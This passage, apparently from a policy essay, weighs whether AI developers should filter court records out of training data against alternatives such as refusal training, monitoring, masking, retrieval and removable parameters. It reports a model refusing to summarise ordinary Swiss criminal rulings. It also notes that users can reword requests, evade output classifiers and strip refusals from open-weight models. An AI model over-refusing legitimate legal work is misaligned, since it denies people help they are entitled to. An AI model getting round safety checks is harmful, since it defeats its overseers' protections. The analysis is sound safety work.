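The main reply is that criminal cases are only part of case law. A filter aimed at criminal methods would leave most disputes over contracts, taxes and divorce in the data, and a model can learn from any of these how to distinguish a precedent. Some evidence suggests that reasoning skills carry over between subjects. The largest LegalOne model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 65.6% to 73.2% during the final stage of training, which used only legal tasks. Hu and colleagues also suggest that models did best on criminal cases because criminal judgments resemble one another. If so, a model may need fewer criminal judgments to learn the pattern.

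This reply is convincing for legal reasoning in general but weaker for criminal law. A model can't learn from divorce appeals when a confession is admissible. Keeping the criminal opinions that deal mainly with procedure would help, if the filter could recognise them.

Another reply is that licensed legal products could keep the full text while general chatbots used filtered data. Lawyers at large firms would then lose almost nothing, but people who use a free chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer or legal software would get worse help. Giving that chatbot a good search tool would reduce the harm, since the opinions would still be free on CourtListener.

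## What developers do now, and the options short of removal

Filtering court records has a cost, so developers have reason to try cheaper measures first. Premise 5 of the argument about methods is that none of these measures would work as well as filtering. Developers already use some of them for other purposes. For example, they train models to refuse dangerous requests, and extending that training to crimes described in court records might add little expense. What developers do with the records themselves is harder to find out, because most publish very little about it.

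### Makers of open datasets

Makers of open legal datasets mostly decide what to include by asking whether they may copy it. For KL3M, Bommarito and colleagues first ask whether a source was free of copyright from the start, then whether it has since entered the public domain, and, failing both, whether its licence allows model training without awkward conditions. Judicial opinions pass the first test. RECAP filings pass partly because the Free Law Project has given up its rights in the archive. This is a weak basis for including briefs, because the project can't give up rights that belong to the lawyers who wrote them.

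None of the tests covers the people named in a record or what a reader could learn to do from it. KL3M's quality score measures how far a document departs from a set of good legal sources, so a clear, well-formatted judgment that explains how a fraud worked would probably score well.

Some other dataset makers clean their text more. The Common Pile replaced email addresses and phone numbers, for example, though the Pile of Law left names in. Dataset makers seem to have written much less about what they do when a court seals a case already in their collection.

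### What AI companies disclose

Since August 2025, EU law has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. For models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

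A company must name its large public datasets, list the web domains it took the most text from, and describe how it removes illegal content. It could do all this without revealing that it used court records. The template lists "legal and official documents" only as an example of a type of text. A company has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the company's public data of that kind. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, about three times all the court text in KL3M. The questions about illegal content don't cover dangerous text that is lawful to publish, and the mandatory sections don't cover documents that a model retrieves while answering.

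The list of domains could reveal more, since it should cover the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, which would probably include any large case-law site. But in August 2026 no company had named the specific websites it crawls, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AIAL, a Dublin research lab that finds and grades these summaries. AIAL also found that companies rarely explain how they keep up with people's requests about their data, or what they do when someone takes down a public dataset they have used. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80 summaries, and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. Most of the largest companies' summaries have grades of C or D.

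Among documents that six developers published in 2026, only the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names collections of case law. It covers Apertus 1.5, an open-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. The collections are a set of Swiss judgments and Multi_Legal_Pile, which combines case law with statutes and contracts from several countries. The institute removed personal information and ran a toxicity filter. It trained the filter on data from the project that produced Celadon, so the filter may share Celadon's sensitivity to violence and have removed some criminal judgments. Researchers could check this because the institute is publishing its data and code.

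The other five are much vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes "legal and government resources" among the main types of website crawled. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions public web pages from the legal sector. Either phrase could refer to judgments, statutes or law firms' blogs. Legal text doesn't come up in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, or DeepSeek's (2026) model card for its open-weight V4 models.

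The companies are no more specific about filtering:

- **OpenAI** uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information, but doesn't specify which kinds.
- **Google** mentions no filter for personal information. It may remove pornographic or violent content, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that it decides this case by case. If "violent" includes descriptions of violence, the filter could delete murder appeals.
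- **Anthropic** devotes one sentence to removing illegal content. In a separate notice on privacy, Anthropic explains that its crawler avoids password-protected pages, which would not keep out opinions on a court's public website.
- **Meta** lists "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and says that it tries to keep out illegal content.
- **DeepSeek** excludes credit card and identity numbers and screens for other personal information. It doesn't mention hazardous text.

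These companies may filter more than they disclose. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports that leading developers increasingly filter pretraining data for safety. But outsiders can't tell whether any of the five has trained on court records, removed them on purpose or lost some to a filter meant for something else.

### Six alternatives

The table compares six measures that would leave most court records in the training data or keep them available in some other way.

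| Measure | Harm it addresses | Main weakness | If anyone can modify the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking passages | Exposure of people; methods, if software can find them | Misses some passages and leaves other copies | Lasts unless someone retrains the model on the original text |
| Takedown and expungement requests | Exposure of people | Doesn't change a model already trained | Doesn't change copies already downloaded |
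| Refusal training | Methods; some exposure of people | Users can reword requests, and the model may refuse lawful ones | Cheap to undo |
| Monitoring use | Mainly methods | Misses careful users and intrudes on confidential work | The developer can't see how people use it |
| Retrieval for verified users | Both | Users can leak records, and checks shut some people out | Still works, because the records were never in the model |
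| Removable parameters | Methods | Related text teaches much of the same knowledge | Works if the developer deletes the parameters before release |

### Refusal training and monitoring

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. One large advantage of refusal training over filtering court records is that it applies wherever the model's knowledge came from. A model that declines to explain invoice fraud will decline whether it learned the method from a judgment, a newspaper or an accounting course, while a filter on court records would affect only what it learned from the judgment.

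A model can judge a request only by the text it is given. An auditor, a defence lawyer and a dishonest bookkeeper might all ask how forged invoices got past an accounts department. Refusing to answer would deny the auditor and the lawyer useful help, but answering would help the bookkeeper. Refusals can also interfere with ordinary court work, as when GPT-OSS declined to summarise some passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Tests with requests based on real judgments suggest that further safety training doesn't reliably make models better at refusing to help with ordinary crime.

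A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use. It can check both requests and answers with a classifier, block an answer or suspend an account. It can also look at a whole conversation, which may reveal a fraud that no single question would. But *Beyond Data Filtering* warns that determined users can get around classifiers that check a model's output, and someone could spread the questions over several accounts. Lawyers also have good reason not to want a company reading their clients' cases.

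These two measures make premise 5 doubtful for ordinary fraud on a hosted model (one that people use through the developer's servers). In the UK fraud study, models gave little help to casual users, though nobody tested determined ones.

Refusal training protects the people named in records less reliably than removal does. Developers can train a model to decline questions about a private person's convictions, but the model has to identify which people are private and still answer a lawyer who refers to a precedent by the defendant's name.

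### Masking and removal requests

Of the six options, masking probably gives the most benefit for the effort when applied to identity numbers, which are easy to find and useless for training. It works much less well for criminal methods, because judges often explain them in everyday words.

The Swiss National AI Institute used a related technique on all of Apertus's pretraining text. The training software skips about one token in every 50, so the model never learns to predict it. This is meant to stop the model from reciting passages longer than about 50 tokens. It might keep a model from reproducing a page of a bank statement, but a model can learn from just a few words that a named person was convicted of theft.

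Removal requests can keep sealed cases out of training data, at least for later models. Apertus's developers already do something similar for whole websites. They checked which sites had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, then deleted those sites' text from web crawls going back to 2013. A developer could do the same for sealed cases if courts or archives supplied a list. That list would identify people whose records a court had sealed, so courts would have to protect it, perhaps by sharing only coded case numbers.

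A system that relies on complaints would help fewer people, since many don't know that a dataset contains their case. Until the next model is ready, a hosted service could block answers about a person who complains, but the block might also affect other people with the same name.

### Retrieval for verified users

A developer could leave sensitive records, such as family cases, exhibits and old minor convictions, out of training and still train on other opinions. It could put the sensitive records in a search index open only to users with a verified identity and purpose. A defence lawyer could then ask a model about an exhibit, and the model would read it and answer.

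The main advantage is that an operator can correct an index. When a court seals a case, the operator can delete its entry so that later searches don't return it.

Verified users may still pass records on, as the minister accused Courtsdesk of doing. Verification can also exclude people who represent themselves, because they have no professional licence to show, even though they may need the records most. The operator could give them access to records from their own cases, but they still couldn't see other cases that might help them.

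Restricted retrieval achieves little for an opinion that any search engine can find. It makes more sense for filings and exhibits, which are harder to obtain and contain more of the exposed numbers.

### Parameters that a developer can remove

Another approach lets a model learn hazardous material but confines the knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests a version of this. The researchers reserve a small part of the model, in one experiment one in 32 of its attention heads and the same share of its hidden units. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved part. When training on text labelled as safe, they turn the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change both parts. After training, the researchers delete the reserved parameters by setting them to zero.

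This method is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. With this method, once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text still mostly changes that part. This could be useful for court records because hazardous passages in judgments are hard to label.

The researchers tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At the same level of other knowledge, the method removed more biology than either of two filters, but it slowed learning of everything else by about 6%. Retraining the model to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained with the stricter filter. Retraining a model whose biology knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after ordinary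 training took only 13 million tokens.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive subject its own module, a small add-on to each layer of the model. A company could switch a module on for verified users and off for everyone else. The researchers tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One modular model replaced five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data.

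Neither filtering nor switching off a module can remove what a model learns from other text. Roland and colleagues also trained a small model on children's stories, with modules for four topics. With the module for deadline stories switched off, the model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through its training. Filtering the stories out of the training data gave a similar figure, 65%. Other children's stories probably teach most of the same language. A module for invoice fraud would have the same problem, because the model could also learn about invoice fraud from news reports and accounting courses.

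Nobody appears to have tried either method on court records. A module for a technical subject, such as drug manufacture, seems more promising than one for simple deception.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model can use all six measures and change them after release. If offenders bypass the refusals, the developer can retrain the model or block the requests. It can also withdraw an old model that repeats a sealed conviction.

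A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it. Maiwald and colleagues point out that whoever runs an open-weight model can remove a classifier that checks its answers, and refusal training is nearly as easy to undo. When a court expunges a case, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on what it does before release, such as masking passages or deleting a module.

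Premise 5 is therefore strongest for open-weight models, because measures short of removal protect least there. But filtering doesn't protect much either, because anyone can retrain the model on the public judgments. The two "uncensored" models in the UK fraud study are also a reason for doubt, since they contained little rare knowledge.

One developer's filter also has limited effect if another developer has trained an open-weight model on the same records, as the makers of Apertus did with Swiss judgments, because an offender can switch models. A person named in a judgment still benefits each time a developer leaves the name out, since many disclosures come from casual questions by people who wouldn't look for another model.

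### The case for keeping everything

Bommarito and colleagues come closest to this position in practice, since KL3M includes opinions, dockets and filings. They consider copyright and contract the most material and manageable legal risks and don't discuss criminal methods, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Henderson and colleagues made parts of it when they defended their own collection.

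No one has shown that court records give offenders help they would otherwise lack, and a filter's mistakes would mostly affect criminal cases. Refusal training and monitoring also cover methods a model learned from other sources. And a developer who keeps all the records doesn't have to decide which parts of the law are too dangerous for a model to learn from.

This is a good argument about criminal methods but a poor one about identity numbers, which a developer can mask at almost no cost.

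### The case for filtering selectively

Henderson and colleagues take this position on personal information. The Swiss National AI Institute follows a version of it by training on case law with personal information removed.

The researchers who filtered biology material did not propose filtering judgments for criminal methods, so this position is again a reconstruction. A sensible version would mask identifying numbers everywhere, leave exhibits out by default, and search opinions only for technical instructions, such as quotations from a manual. It would keep ordinary accounts of fraud and theft. This would remove the material that is least useful for learning about law and most likely to cause harm.

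It is hard to decide what counts as technical instructions and to find out how common they are. A developer could start by having experts read a few thousand exhibits and a few thousand opinions. If the experts found almost no instructions in the opinions, the developer could stop screening opinions for them and avoid the false alarms that screening causes.

### The case for excluding the source

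No one appears to have argued publicly for leaving all court records out of training, so this argument is also a reconstruction. The closest proposal is the European regulators' draft advice to leave out websites likely to hold sensitive information.

The best argument for exclusion is that a developer can't tell which convictions a court will later expunge or which allegations a judge will reject. Leaving out the whole source avoids both problems and needs no classifier. Outsiders could also check this policy more easily, because a company can state plainly that it didn't use CourtListener or RECAP. Lawyers could still retrieve the records in their current form. The model's general ability would probably suffer little, judging by the experiment that left legal text out of the Pile.

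The case for removal is much stronger for filings than for opinions. Filings may contain exposed account numbers, one side's untested allegations and a private lawyer's copyrighted prose, while opinions give the court's decision and often the reason an allegation failed. Copies of excluded opinions would also remain elsewhere on the web, and excluding opinions would do the most damage in small countries with little other legal text. A developer who excluded only filings would avoid these losses and still remove most of the court text in KL3M.
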